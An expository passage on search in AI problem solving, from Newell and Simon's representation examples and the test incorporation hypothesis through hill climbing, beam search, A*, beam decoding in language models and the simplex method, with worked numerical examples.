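A different representation can also remove the need for search. Newell and Simon illustrated this with the mutilated checkerboard. An ordinary board has 64 squares, and 32 tiles can cover it if each tile covers two neighbouring squares. The problem is whether 31 tiles can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off.

Someone could show that the task is impossible by trying every arrangement of the tiles, but counting the squares of each colour is much quicker and requires placing no tiles. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the mutilated board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles would cover 31 of each and therefore cannot cover this board.

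Simon and Newell had given a similar example about a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players. The question is how to pair the players so that the tournament needs as few matches as possible. The number of possible pairings is enormous, but each match eliminates exactly one player and 108 players must be eliminated, so every arrangement takes 108 matches.

Simon and Newell thought it an exaggeration to conclude from such cases that the real problem solving is over once somebody has found the right problem space. A person who has just solved one chess problem already has a suitable space for the next, but that does not make the next one trivial.

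Newell and Simon also raised the opposite possibility, that changing the representation only moves the search from a space of possible solutions to a space of possible representations. They offered this tentatively and called the discovery of representations largely unexplored territory. Developing the suggestion would require specifying what generates the representations and what evaluates them, since otherwise "search" would mean no more than having an idea.

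Burns and Vollmeyer attempted this 25 years later. They proposed that people search among general models of how a task works, as well as among possible rules and particular situations. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a person can look for a sequence of moves or for a rule that works with any number of discs, such as one that makes the first move depend on whether the number is odd or even. They suggested analogy as one possible generator of models, and their test was whether the current model seems to work. The search for models has no final goal, because a better understanding may always be possible. They presented the theory as speculative and said they understood the space of models least.

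## Moving knowledge from the test into the generator

Counting the colours on the mutilated checkerboard replaces a great deal of search with a small piece of knowledge. Newell proposed a general account of this exchange in his 1969 chapter *Heuristic Programming: Ill-Structured Problems*, reprinted in NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980). He asked how the rough methods of early AI programs relate to the exact methods of mathematics, and how much information about a problem each kind requires.

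### Generality against power

Newell divided a method into a problem statement, a procedure, and a justification. The problem statement sets out when the method applies, and the justification shows that the procedure works. The quadratic formula, for instance, applies to any equation of the form aX² + bX + c = 0. Its procedure is a short calculation, and its justification is that substituting the result for X in aX² + bX + c gives 0.

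A method is more general if its problem statement covers more problems. It is more powerful if it solves more of the problems it covers, finds better solutions, or uses less time or memory. Newell argued that generality limits power. Each condition in the problem statement is a fact that the procedure can exploit, so a method with few conditions has few facts to exploit. A method can also be weaker than necessary if its procedure ignores some of those facts.

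His example of a powerful method was the simplex method for linear programming. A factory might use it to find the most profitable amount of each product to make. The method applies only if all the relations are linear, which here means that profit and the use of materials both rise in proportion to the amounts made.

Generate-and-test, which Newell called "the weak method par excellence", is at the other extreme. It requires only a generator and a test. People use it when they can't remember where they left a sock and look in one place after another.

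A slightly stronger method is *match*. Suppose we want to know whether the formula "(p or q) implies ((p or q) or (r implies p))" has the form "x implies (x or y)", where x and y can stand for any formulas. A generate-and-test program would write out formulas of this form one by one and compare each with the given formula. A matching program goes through the formula and the form side by side. It finds that x must be "p or q", that the second x agrees with the first, and that y must be "r implies p". The work depends on the length of the form, even though infinitely many formulas have that form. Unlike generate-and-test, match requires a single form that describes the whole set of possible solutions.

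Newell also used power to explain why some problems seem ill structured. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) summarizes his view as saying that these are the problems for which only weak methods are available. Choosing a warehouse site is routine for a firm with a good procedure for it, but ill structured for a firm without one. Newell contrasted this with the view of Walter Reitman, who held that the heuristic programs of the time were a special case because they all had exact tests, whereas nobody can say exactly what would count as making a silk purse from a sow's ear. Reitman's point also limits what follows, since knowledge can move out of a test only if there is a test.

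### Solving an equation without a wrong guess

Newell and Simon's 1975 lecture contains a small example of knowledge changing place. They used a linear equation written with letters, and 5X + 3 = 2X + 15 is one of that kind. A naive generator counts up from 0, and the test compares the two sides:

| X | 5X + 3 | 2X + 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | fail |
| 1 | 8 | 17 | fail |
| 2 | 13 | 19 | fail |
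| 3 | 18 | 21 | fail |
| 4 | 23 | 23 | pass |

Someone who knows algebra proceeds differently:

1. Subtract 2X from both sides, which gives 3X + 3 = 15.
2. Subtract 3 from both sides, which gives 3X = 12.
3. Divide both sides by 3, which gives X = 4.

This procedure also generates expressions, but Newell and Simon remarked that its generator "incorporates some of the tests the solution must satisfy". To pass the test, an expression must have the form "X = a number", and that number must make the two sides of the original equation equal.

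The generator preserves equality by using only steps that leave the solution unchanged. All three of its expressions are true when X is 4 and false otherwise. It never produces 3X = 18, which would come from subtracting 3 from the left side and adding it to the right. It works towards the required form by comparing each expression with that form and removing a difference, such as the 2X on the right. The test then only has to check whether X stands alone.

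Algebra saves more trials when the answer is larger. For 5X + 3 = 2X + 3,000,003, counting up from 0 takes 1,000,001 trials, while the algebra still takes three steps. But the rules of the algebraic generator have to be right. Multiplying both sides by zero keeps them equal, but it produces 0 = 0, which is true for every number.

Newell and Simon counted this as search but admitted it was an odd example, because "though there were a few trials, there was no error". The example fits the generate-and-evaluate template poorly because the procedure never has two candidates to choose between and never rejects one.

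### The test incorporation hypothesis

In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, a paper submitted to the 1986 AAAI conference on AI, Bennett and Dietterich asked how far this process can go. They credited Newell's chapter with the idea of a theory in which every problem-solving method is an improvement on generate-and-test. Newell was more cautious about one part of this. He called generate-and-test, match and hill climbing building blocks for more complex methods, and he conceded that researchers might have found so few methods partly because the field was young and they read each other's papers.

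*Test incorporation* means changing the generator so that every candidate it produces is certain to pass some part of the test. The program can then drop that part. Bennett and Dietterich hypothesized that a series of such changes can turn a naive generate-and-test procedure into any other method. They tried this on the weak methods, the closest relatives of generate-and-test.

The hypothesis would be empty if the starting procedure could contain anything, so the procedure was limited to one generator and one test. Every candidate had to be a possible answer to the whole problem. The generator could contain only the knowledge needed to produce members of some set, and the test only the knowledge needed to recognize a solution. The generator was also assumed to draw at random, possibly repeating itself, and to give no signal when it had produced everything. Under these restrictions, any cleverness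 in the finished method must have come from the test.

No single naive procedure can handle every problem, because problems require different kinds of answers. Someone looking through a list of 20 hotels may want any hotel with a lift, all the hotels with lifts, or the cheapest one with a lift. Bennett and Dietterich called these *find-one*, *find-all* and *find-best* problems.

| Problem | Candidate | What the test checks | Possible candidates |
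|---|---|---|---|
| Find one | a hotel | it has a lift | 20 |
| Find all | a set of hotels | each has a lift, and no hotel with a lift is missing | 1,048,576 |
| Find best | a hotel and a set that contains it | the set passes both checks above, and the hotel is the cheapest in it | 10,485,760 |

The last row is complicated because a simpler version runs into the car seller's difficulty. A test that receives a single hotel can't determine whether it is the cheapest without the prices of the others. If the test produces the others itself, it contains a generator and can solve the whole problem alone. Bennett and Dietterich found no way to meet all their requirements, so they compromised by letting the generator supply a set of alternatives with each candidate, which makes its output more than an answer.

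If only one hotel is the cheapest with a lift, only one of the ten million pairs passes. The naive procedure would need about ten million draws on average to choose from a list of 20. Nobody would use it, but four changes turn it into the ordinary procedure:

1. The program looks inside the generator of sets, finds the part that produces single hotels, and checks each one for a lift before adding it to the set.
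2. It checks whether the set is complete as the set grows, instead of waiting for a complete set to turn up by chance.
3. It replaces the check for "cheapest in the set" with a comparison between each new hotel and the cheapest so far.
4. It goes through the list in order, so that reaching the end shows that the set is complete.

```
best = none
for each hotel in the list:
    if hotel has a lift and (best is none or hotel is cheaper than best):
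        best = hotel
return best
```

This takes 20 checks and at most 19 comparisons. It works because the cheapest hotel can be found by comparing two hotels at a time. Bennett and Dietterich pointed out that some standards can't be applied this way, such as being the point nearest to the centre of mass of a set, which for numbers on a line is their average. The average of 0, 1 and 5 is 2, so 1 is the nearest. Adding 20 to the set raises the average to 6.5 and makes 5 the nearest, but a program that kept only the best so far would already have discarded 5.

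### From complete candidates to heuristic search

Most AI programs build their candidates step by step, so deriving heuristic search requires looking further inside the generator. Bennett and Dietterich used a generator that keeps a store of unfinished paths. It picks a path from the store and a step to add, checks that the step is legal at that point, and puts the longer path back. If the path is complete, the generator also passes it to the test.

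The easiest change is to build the legality check into the choice of step. At the start of the Tower of Hanoi, there are six ways to choose a peg to move from and another to move to, but only two are legal. The improved generator produces only those two.

Other changes affect which path and which step the generator prefers. If it prefers steps that reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal, the result is means-ends analysis. The description of the goal, which was part of the test, now guides the choice of steps. If the generator always prefers the newest path, the result is depth-first search. Bennett and Dietterich claimed that simple changes to this generator also give breadth-first search, beam search and A*.

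These derivations stretch their definition of incorporation, which was supposed to guarantee that candidates pass part of the test. A preference, like the driver's for roads that lead towards the hospital, only makes success more likely. Depth-first search fits the definition even less well, because "take the newest path" is a rule about the order of work that someone has to add, and is not part of a test for a solution.

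### The counterexample

Bennett and Dietterich found their clearest failure in hill climbing, which moves from one candidate to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. It returns the best candidate overall only if two conditions hold:

- any candidate that is better than all its neighbours is also the best of all;
- of any two neighbours, one is better than the other, so there is no level ground.

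Both conditions depend on the generator and the original test for "best" together, and neither part contains them on its own. The generator's steps determine which candidates are neighbours, and the test determines which of them is better.

A program searches the row of numbers 2, 5, 9, 6, 3 by moving one place left or right at each step. If it looks for the highest number and moves only to higher ones, it reaches 9 from either end. If the first two numbers are swapped, the row becomes 5, 2, 9, 6, 3, and the program stops at 5 when it starts from the left. The numbers and the test are the same, but the generator's steps now connect the numbers differently. Changing the test can cause the same failure. In the original row, a program looking for the lowest number stops at 3 if it starts from the right, although 2 is lower.

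Hill climbing therefore cannot be derived just by taking the test apart. Someone must first show that the two conditions hold, then use them to replace the test with one that checks only whether any neighbour is better. The new test doesn't need the set of all solutions, and it can then be moved into the generator. The program keeps one current candidate and accepts a neighbour only if it is better. When the generator has tried every step from the current candidate and found no improvement, that candidate must be the answer, so no separate test remains.

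Bennett and Dietterich concluded that their hypothesis was false, but that the theory could be kept if it also allowed transformations that rewrite the test to suit the generator. This concession is substantial because rewriting the test requires knowledge about the problem that the naive procedure did not contain, so not everything in the finished method came from the test.

### Knowledge the test does not contain

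In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett developed the idea with a database that records each person's sex and parents. The program has to find all pairs of full brothers, meaning two different males, x and y, who share two different parents. The naive generator produces every combination of four people, and the test checks eight conditions, such as "x is male" and "y is a child of the first parent".

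The next table shows the effect of the changes for a database of 100 people, 50 of them male. Nobody in it has more than two recorded parents or four recorded children.

| Change to the generator | Most combinations left to test |
|---|---|
| none | 100,000,000 |
| choose only males for x | 50,000,000 |
| take one parent from x's record | 1,000,000 |
| take the other parent from x's record too | 20,000 |
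| never use the same parent twice | 5,000 |
| take y from the children of one of the parents | 200 |

The program still has to check that y is male, that y also has the other parent, and that y is not x. Dietterich and Bennett could not incorporate these conditions at that point.

A programmer would probably also make the program stop looking for x's parents once it has found two. No series of test incorporations leads to this improvement, because it relies on the fact that nobody has more than two parents. The test requires brothers to share two parents, but it doesn't include this fact, which isn't needed to recognize brothers.

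The form of the knowledge also matters. If the database listed couples with their sons and daughters, the generator would have nothing to look up for the conditions about parents. Someone would first have to redefine full brothers as two different sons of one couple. The program could then go through the couples and produce pairs of sons directly.

Incorporation also requires access to the inner workings of both the test and the generator. In Simon's safe example, the inner workings of the test are accessible only if the dials click.

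Some of the test may become available only during the search. In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 100, a player who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs 50.5 guesses on average. A player who hears "too high" or "too low" instead of "wrong" needs at most seven by always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Dietterich and Bennett treated each answer as a piece of the test that the player builds into the generator. After hearing that 50 is too low, for example, the player considers only 51 to 100. Similarly, the cyclist who remembers which lock codes have failed doesn't try them again.

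They found the same pattern in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. Given only a chemical formula, its generator typically produced millions of possible structures. DENDRAL succeeded by using the molecule's mass spectrum, a measurement of the fragments the molecule breaks into, to constrain which structures the generator produced.

### The universal weak method

John Laird and Newell had already proposed a different way to relate the weak methods to one another. Their 1983 paper, *A Universal Weak Method*, described a single way of organizing knowledge that produces whatever search behaviour suits the knowledge available, and demonstrated it with a variety of weak methods on a set of tasks.

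According to Bennett and Dietterich, the scheme consists of a core program and a set of additions called *method increments*. Both are collections of rules in Soar, an architecture for building problem solvers. Adding an increment means adding its rules to the others, and the rules interact only through preferences about what to do next. For example, an increment with a preference for steps towards higher-scoring situations would make the core program behave like a hill climber, without anyone having to write a separate hill-climbing program or tell the system to switch to one.

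The two theories explain different things. Laird and Newell's explains how one system can show many kinds of search, depending on what it knows, but not how to make a slow problem solver faster. Bennett and Dietterich objected that people still have to devise the increments. They also quoted Laird and Newell, who admitted that this automatic use of knowledge must fail once the knowledge becomes complex enough, but could not say at what point.

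The theories also predict different internal structures for a finished system. In the universal weak method, each piece of knowledge remains a separate rule, which someone could remove to see how the behaviour changes. Test incorporation merges knowledge into the generator, where it may no longer exist as a separate part. The contrast isn't absolute. A later version of Soar could store what it had learned while working on a subgoal and use it to choose actions directly, which Bennett and Dietterich regarded as a simple form of test incorporation.

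### When no test is left

For an easy equation such as X + 3 = 7, incorporation can move the entire test into the generator, which then produces only 4. This answer is certain to be right, so it doesn't need checking. The program has no alternatives, test or score, and someone who saw only the program could not tell that it began as a search through the whole numbers.

Incorporation by itself adds no knowledge. The improved program gives the same answer as the naive one with less work. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, noted that some programs that supposedly learn appear completely static to an observer who considers only what they know. Dietterich and Bennett concluded that intelligence lies in the ability to turn knowledge into efficient action, not in performing a task efficiently. On their view, a program that has incorporated its whole test may be excellent at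 one task without being intelligent, because it can't incorporate anything new.

They also imagined a program that would make the improvements automatically by searching versions of a problem solver for the fastest one that still gives the right answers. Such a program cannot be fully general, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same results. But limited versions are possible, and they show that a search can produce a program that solves problems without searching.

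The improved program is less flexible. If someone replaces the test, the generator that counts up from 0 can also solve X² − 5X + 6 = 0, finding a solution, 2, on its third trial. The three steps of algebra are useless for this equation. Similarly, a hotel website that has stopped listing hotels without lifts can't help a customer who no longer needs a lift but does need parking. This is Newell's exchange of generality for power, though Bennett and Dietterich warned that incorporation doesn't account for the whole exchange. Generality also depends on how easily the generator and the test can be divided into parts. The path-extending generator can incorporate many kinds of knowledge, while a generator that draws whole candidates at random has few places to add it.

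Replacing the test is therefore one way to find out how much of it has moved into a program's generator, if the program still has a separate test to replace. Many programs lie between the extremes. The finished program for finding brothers still searches, since it generates up to 200 combinations and rejects those that fail. But it checks only three of the eight original conditions, so it doesn't contain a complete statement of its goal.

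## Hill climbing, beam search and A*

The steps of textbook search algorithms are all published, and the generator is usually separate from the test or score. This makes it fairly easy to apply the four questions about how a process produces candidates and uses their scores. The simplest of these algorithms have a test but no score.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Koenig (2019), in *Heuristic Search*, gives a skeleton for algorithms that build a search tree:

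1. Start with a tree that has one node, the starting situation.
2. If no unexpanded node remains, stop without a solution.
3. Pick an unexpanded node.
4. If it passes the test for a solution, here called the *goal test*, stop and return the path from the root to it.
5. Otherwise *expand* it by adding a child for each situation that an operator can produce from it.
6. Go back to step 2.

The unexpanded nodes form the *frontier*, and the algorithms differ in which node they choose in step 3. Breadth-first search picks the node that has been in the frontier longest, so it finishes each level before starting the next. Depth-first search picks the most recently added node.

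The following tree shows the difference. The numbers are scores, where higher is better, but these two algorithms ignore them.

```
Start 3
├── A 5
│   ├── A1 6
│   └── A2 3
└── B 4
    ├── B1 9
    └── B2 2
```

Breadth-first search examines Start, A, B, A1, A2, B1 and B2 in that order. Depth-first search examines Start, A, A1, A2, B, B1 and B2. If both B and A1 pass the goal test, breadth-first search returns the path to B and depth-first search returns the path to A1.

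Breadth-first search always finds a solution with the fewest steps, but its frontier can become enormous. With ten branches at every node, the frontier holds a million nodes at the sixth level, while depth-first search holds at most 55. However, depth-first search can follow an endless branch and never reach a solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, it might move the small disc back and forth forever unless the program checks for repeated positions.

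The generator in both algorithms is the expansion step. A separate goal test determines what the program returns but does not affect where it looks next. Such methods are usually called *uninformed search*. *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, from an older edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, says that they ignore where they are going until they find a goal.

Strictly, then, they fit Newell and Simon's definition of a problem but not the generate-and-evaluate template, which needs a score for how promising each node is. Breadth-first search uses depth to choose which node to expand next, always taking one with the lowest depth, but depth doesn't measure how promising a node is.

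### Hill climbing

Hill climbing uses the scores and keeps only one candidate at a time:

1. Take a starting candidate and score it.
2. Produce its neighbours and score each of them.
3. If no neighbour scores higher than the current candidate, return the current candidate.
4. Otherwise, make the highest-scoring neighbour the current candidate and go back to step 2.

In the tree, a node's neighbours are the nodes directly above and below it. The program starts at 3, compares A (5) with B (4), and moves to A. From there it moves to A1, which scores 6. The only neighbour of A1 is A, which is worse, so the program returns A1. It never produces B1, the best candidate in the tree, because B scored slightly lower than A.

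Hill climbing fits the template well. Step 2 generates candidates, the scores determine which one the program keeps, and the program returns a candidate it has scored. A programmer can also change the scoring without changing the code that finds neighbours. But unlike the test in basic generate-and-test, the scores affect what that code produces. If B had scored 6 instead of 4, the program would have produced B's children instead of A's.

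A1 is a *local maximum*, a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not necessarily the best of all. Bennett and Dietterich had to rule out misleading local maxima before they could derive hill climbing from generate-and-test. One remedy is to restart from random places and remember the best result. *4.10.2 Local Search for Optimization*, from the same older edition of the textbook, describes this procedure and the difficulty of telling whether its result is the best possible. For example, finding a candidate that scores 6 doesn't show whether another one scores 9.

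Minsky argued that on really difficult problems, finding any significant peak is usually a worse problem than false peaks, because most small changes make no difference to the score and a few make a large difference. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after flat-topped hills. The name has no connection with mesa-optimizers. Simon's silent safe is an extreme case, since the score doesn't change until the whole combination is right.

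He also explained why hill climbing is attractive. If a machine has 100 dials and a meter that shows how well it is doing, an operator can nudge each dial in turn, note how the meter responds, and then move every dial in the direction that helps. This takes about 100 trials for each move, whereas trying every combination of "up" and "down" would take 2^100. Doubling the number of dials only doubles the trials needed for each move.

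Like hill climbing, gradient descent moves step by step towards a better score. It adjusts the weights of a neural network, calculating the direction of each step from the network's equations instead of nudging the weights one at a time. In its basic form, it computes one new setting of the weights and moves there, without producing several neighbours and choosing among them, so it fits the template less well than hill climbing does.

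Hill climbing needs no goal test, because it stops when it can no longer improve. Minsky observed that a device which only picks the better of two trials does not define a goal, but does define progress if its choices are *transitive*, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. If Z beat X instead, a program could keep moving to a better option and go in circles. The program above avoids this because it compares numerical scores, which are always transitive.

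### Beam search

Beam search reduces the risk of dropping a good branch too early by keeping several candidates. The number it keeps is its *width*:

1. Put the starting candidate in the beam.
2. Produce and score all the children of every candidate in the beam.
3. Keep the highest-scoring children, up to the width, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to a chosen depth, then return the highest-scoring candidate in the beam.

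With a width of 2, the program keeps both A and B. It then produces their four children, keeps those scoring 9 and 6, and returns 9. With a width of 1, it would keep only A and return 6, as hill climbing did. But a beam search of width 1 continues to the chosen depth even if every child is worse than its parent, whereas hill climbing would stop there.

Keeping a fixed number of candidates makes deep searches feasible. With ten branches at each node and a width of ten, the search generates 1,910 candidates to reach depth 20, whereas the last level of the full tree alone has 10^20. The program permanently discards the other candidates, so it can miss better ones further down. Suppose Start had a third child, C, with a score of 3 and a child of its own that scored 20. A beam of width 2 would discard C at the first level and never return to it, even if A and B led only to low scores.

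A wider beam can give a worse result. Suppose B's children score 9 and 8, and the tree has a third level, where the child of A1 scores 10 and every other node scores 7. A beam of width 1 keeps A, then A1, and reaches the 10. A beam of width 2 keeps B's two children at the second level, drops A1, and returns 7. A beam of width 3 keeps A1 as well and reaches the 10.

Beam search had an early success in speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes two systems that represented the permitted sentences as paths through a network. Dragon, first demonstrated in 1974, searched all the paths in parallel to find the one that best matched the recording. Harpy, from 1976, kept only the best path and those that scored almost as well at each decision point. It never had to backtrack, but it wasn't guaranteed to find the best overall match. With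 a vocabulary of 1,011 words, it got 3% of the words wrong and was about ten times faster than its designers' target. These figures don't isolate the effect of the beam, because Harpy also had other improvements, including knowledge compiled into the network beforehand.

Like hill climbing, beam search has a generator and separable scores, keeps candidates according to those scores, and returns a candidate it has scored. But whether it keeps a candidate depends on the other candidates as well as on the candidate's own score. For example, A1 scored 6 throughout, and the program kept or discarded it depending on what else was in the beam.

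### Greedy best-first search

The scores so far have measured how good a candidate is, but in route finding the score often estimates how much remains to be done. *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* defines this estimate, h(n), as the estimated cost of the cheapest path from node n to a goal. *Greedy best-first search* follows Koenig's skeleton and always picks the node with the lowest h.

Here is a small road map with a start S, two junctions A and B, and a goal G.

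| Road | Cost |
|---|---|
| S to A | 1 |
| A to G | 5 |
| S to B | 2 |
| B to G | 2 |

The estimates are h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 2, and h(G) = 0 because nothing remains to be done at the goal. Greedy best-first search works as follows:

1. It expands S, which puts A and B on the frontier.
2. It picks A, because 1 is lower than 2, and expands it. This puts G on the frontier.
3. It picks G, because 0 is lower than 2, and returns the path S–A–G, which costs 6.

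The path through B costs only 4. The program missed it because the estimate for A was much too low and because it ignored what each path had cost so far.

It can also fail to return anything. The lecture slides *Informed Search* describe a program that keeps going back and forth between the Romanian towns of Iasi and Neamt, each time picking the one that looks better. Recording the places it has visited prevents this on a finite map, but doesn't make the routes shorter.

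### A* and the cheapest path

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) combined the estimate h with the cost so far. According to Wikipedia's _A* search algorithm_, the work was part of a project to build Shakey, a mobile robot. Nilsson first proposed a method guided by h alone, and Raphael suggested adding the cost so far.

The rule is

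f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path the program has found from the start to n, and f(n) estimates the total cost of a solution that goes through n. For a search tree, the algorithm is:

1. Put the start on the frontier and calculate its f.
2. Pick the frontier node with the lowest f. If there is a tie, prefer a goal.
3. If that node is a goal, stop and return the path to it.
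4. Otherwise, expand it, calculate f for its children, put them on the frontier, and go back to step 2.

On the same road map, this gives the following run:

| Node picked | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 1 = 2; B: 2 + 2 = 4 |
| A | B: 4; G through A: 6 + 0 = 6 |
| B | G through B: 4 + 0 = 4; G through A: 6 |
| G through B | returns S–B–G, cost 4 |

After the second pick, the program already has a complete path to the goal. It doesn't return this path, because it tests for the goal only when it picks a node, and B has a lower f. A version that tested nodes as soon as it produced them would have returned 6.

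A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Both estimates on the map meet this condition, since the true remaining costs are 5 from A and 2 from B. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael instead called an algorithm admissible if it is certain to find a cheapest path. They proved that A* has this property when h never overestimates.

The reason is fairly simple in a search tree. Let C be the cost of a cheapest solution.

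1. Until the program picks the end of that solution, one of the solution's nodes is always on the frontier. It begins with the start, and expanding each node puts the next one there.
2. That node has an f of at most C, because g is the true cost of getting to it and h doesn't exceed the true cost of continuing.
3. A complete path that costs more than C has an f equal to its cost, because h is 0 at a goal.
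4. The program picks the lowest f, so it cannot pick the more expensive path first.

In the example, C is 4. The program cannot return the path with cost 6 while B is on the frontier with an f of 4.

To reach a solution eventually, the program also needs each node to have a finite number of children and every step to cost at least some fixed amount above zero. Without that minimum cost, a road could pass through infinitely many junctions, with successive stretches costing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total would never reach 1, so the program could follow that road forever and never get to a solution on the frontier that costs 2.

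An estimate can be far too low without breaking the guarantee. The estimate for A is a fifth of the true value, but this only makes the program expand A unnecessarily. Raising it to 4 would give A an f of 5, and the program would go straight to B. Overestimating is more serious. If h(B) were 5, B would have an f of 7, and the program would return the path costing 6.

Different paths on a road map can meet at the same junction, so the map is not a tree. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give an example in which the program first reaches a node at a cost of 7 and later finds a path to it that costs 6. The program then lowers g for that node. If it has already expanded the node, it puts the node back on the frontier so that it can correct the costs of paths that continue from there.

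### Where the estimates come from

A common way to find an admissible estimate is to remove some of the problem's restrictions and solve the easier problem. For example, any route a car can take by road is also possible for a car that can drive anywhere, so the shortest route in the easier problem cannot be longer than the shortest route by road. Straight-line distance is therefore an admissible estimate when the goal is to find the shortest route.

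At Mill Street, the heuristic misled a program that used nothing else. A* would also start along Mill Street, but every metre beside the river would add to g until the bridge had the lower f.

If the objective is time, *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* suggests dividing the straight-line distance by the maximum speed. If nobody can drive faster than 60 kilometres an hour, a hospital 6 kilometres away is at least 6 minutes away. A* might miss the quickest route if the programmer used a typical speed of 30 kilometres an hour instead. That would give an estimate of 12 minutes, which is probably more realistic but is too high for a junction on a fast road from which the journey takes 8 minutes.

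Such an estimate can still be worth using. Nilsson's textbook *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the estimate may be easier to compute and may reduce the number of nodes the program expands. It may therefore suit people who need a decent route quickly.

At the other extreme, a programmer can set h to 0 everywhere. The program then expands the path with the lowest total weight so far. It still finds a solution with the lowest total weight, but usually does more work.

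The expansion code is the same in all these cases, so scoring in A* can be separated from producing paths. The score determines which path the program expands next and which complete path it returns. Most of the paths it scores are incomplete. For example, the program scores S–A to decide whether to extend it, but never considers returning it as an answer.

### Goal test, objective and estimate

People use "evaluation" for several things that happen in a run like this one. The road map makes it possible to compare them for the same paths:

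| | S–A | S–A–G | S–B–G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal test | fail | pass | pass |
| Path cost | 1 so far | 6 | 4 |
| Estimate of the remaining cost, h | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score that orders A*, f | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The objective is to find a complete path with the lowest cost. The goal test and h each give the same result for the last two paths, so only the path cost shows that S–B–G is better. The unfinished path has an f of 2, although every solution through A has a path cost of at least 6.

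Suppose an engineer sees only the scores that greedy best-first search uses to choose nodes. The program picks A with a score of 1 and then G with a score of 0. The engineer could correctly conclude that the program chooses nodes with low scores, but not that it is searching for low-cost routes, because path cost plays no part in the run. The program's owner may have wanted the lowest-cost route and used greedy search as a quick approximation, but that goal is not part of the program.

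An observer can learn more about the objective from A*, because f includes path cost. Even so, the first score after the start is 2, which is not the cost of any solution. The number that is easiest to see during a run may therefore be an estimate that guides the search, part of the objective, or a mixture of the two. A researcher who finds such a number inside a trained network would have to establish which it is before calling it the network's objective.

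The objective is easier to see in *depth-first branch-and-bound search*, which *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* also describes. The program stores the lowest-cost complete path found so far, along with its cost, and drops any path whose cost plus h is at least that high. On the road map, it might find S–A–G first and store 6. B has an f of 4, which is below 6, so the program continues through B, finds S–B–G, and replaces 6 with 4. The stored number is always the actual cost of a solution. In local search for optimization, the evaluation function is usually the objective itself.

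### Beam search in language models

A language model is a network that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). A program writes a sentence by choosing tokens one after another. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several partial sentences.

The score of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

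p(sentence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × …

Suppose the first word is "The" with probability 0.5 or "A" with probability 0.4. The best continuation after "The" has probability 0.4, and the best after "A" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "The" and ends with a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of width 2 also keeps "A" and finds a sentence with a score of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. As in the first tree, the first step that scored highest did not lead to the best final result.

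The score also resembles the path cost in A*. If a token's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, adding the costs gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. The two sentences then have costs of about 1.61 and 1.02. Beam search therefore ranks partial sentences by something like g, the cost so far, with no h to estimate how well they can continue. It also tends to favour shorter sentences when comparing finished sentences of different lengths. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each score about 0.11, and twenty score about 0.01.

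A user normally wants an answer that is true or useful. If a poorly trained model assigns a higher probability to "Sydney" than to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, a search for the most probable answer will return "Sydney", and a wider beam will not correct the error. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, makes the related point that decoding methods that keep several candidates score them by the likelihood of their tokens and have little ability to assess progress towards a goal.

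Tree of Thoughts, the method that Sharon analyses, works with longer steps. A search program prompts the language model to propose several next steps in an argument, and often to rate how promising they are, then selects which to continue. Sharon keeps these ratings separate from the goal test and notes that some earlier descriptions merged the two. The difference matters because a half-finished proof can be very promising but still fail the goal test.

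In both methods, people wrote the program that keeps and discards candidates, and the model supplies probabilities, proposals or ratings. A system can therefore use a language model to search even if the model itself has not learned to search.

### Optimizing without branching

A program can also find the best answer without comparing candidates. Newell and Simon gave linear programming as an example. They said it may require a lot of computation, but the search doesn't branch, and every step leads towards a solution.

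Suppose a workshop earns £30 for each chair and £20 for each table. It has enough wood for four pieces of furniture a day, and enough seats for three chairs. The simplex method, which Newell used as his example of a powerful method, begins with no furniture and proceeds as follows:

1. Making chairs would raise the profit, so it increases their number until the seats run out. The plan is now three chairs, for £90.
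2. Making tables would also raise the profit, so it increases their number until the wood runs out. The plan is three chairs and one table, for £110.
3. No further change would raise the profit, so it stops.

The search could have begun with tables. Four tables use all the wood and earn £80. Replacing a table with a chair then gains £10, and after three replacements the plan is again three chairs and one table. In the first tree, by contrast, the hill climber missed the best answer because it chose A instead of B.

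The order makes no difference to the final profit because linear problems have no false peaks. If a better plan existed, the method could move towards it in a straight line from the current plan. Every plan on that line would stay within the limits, and the profit would rise from the first step. A plan that no small change can improve must therefore be the best. Newell and Simon contrasted such problems with the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. A program can seldom avoid a branching search in that problem.

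The simplex method can accurately be described as hill climbing from one plan to the next, but it doesn't work out several plans and compare their profits. It uses the figures £30 and £20, together with the limits, to find a change that will help, and it never has to return to a plan it passed over. Its objective is still written out in full, and it finds the exact maximum.

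## Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

A* returns one of the paths in its tree, and beam search returns one of its candidate sentences. A chess program also builds a tree, sometimes with millions of branches, but it returns a single move, which anyone who knows the rules could have listed without searching. Newell and Simon noted in their 1975 lecture that a chess program searches to "evaluate (test)" the moves it might play, not to generate them.

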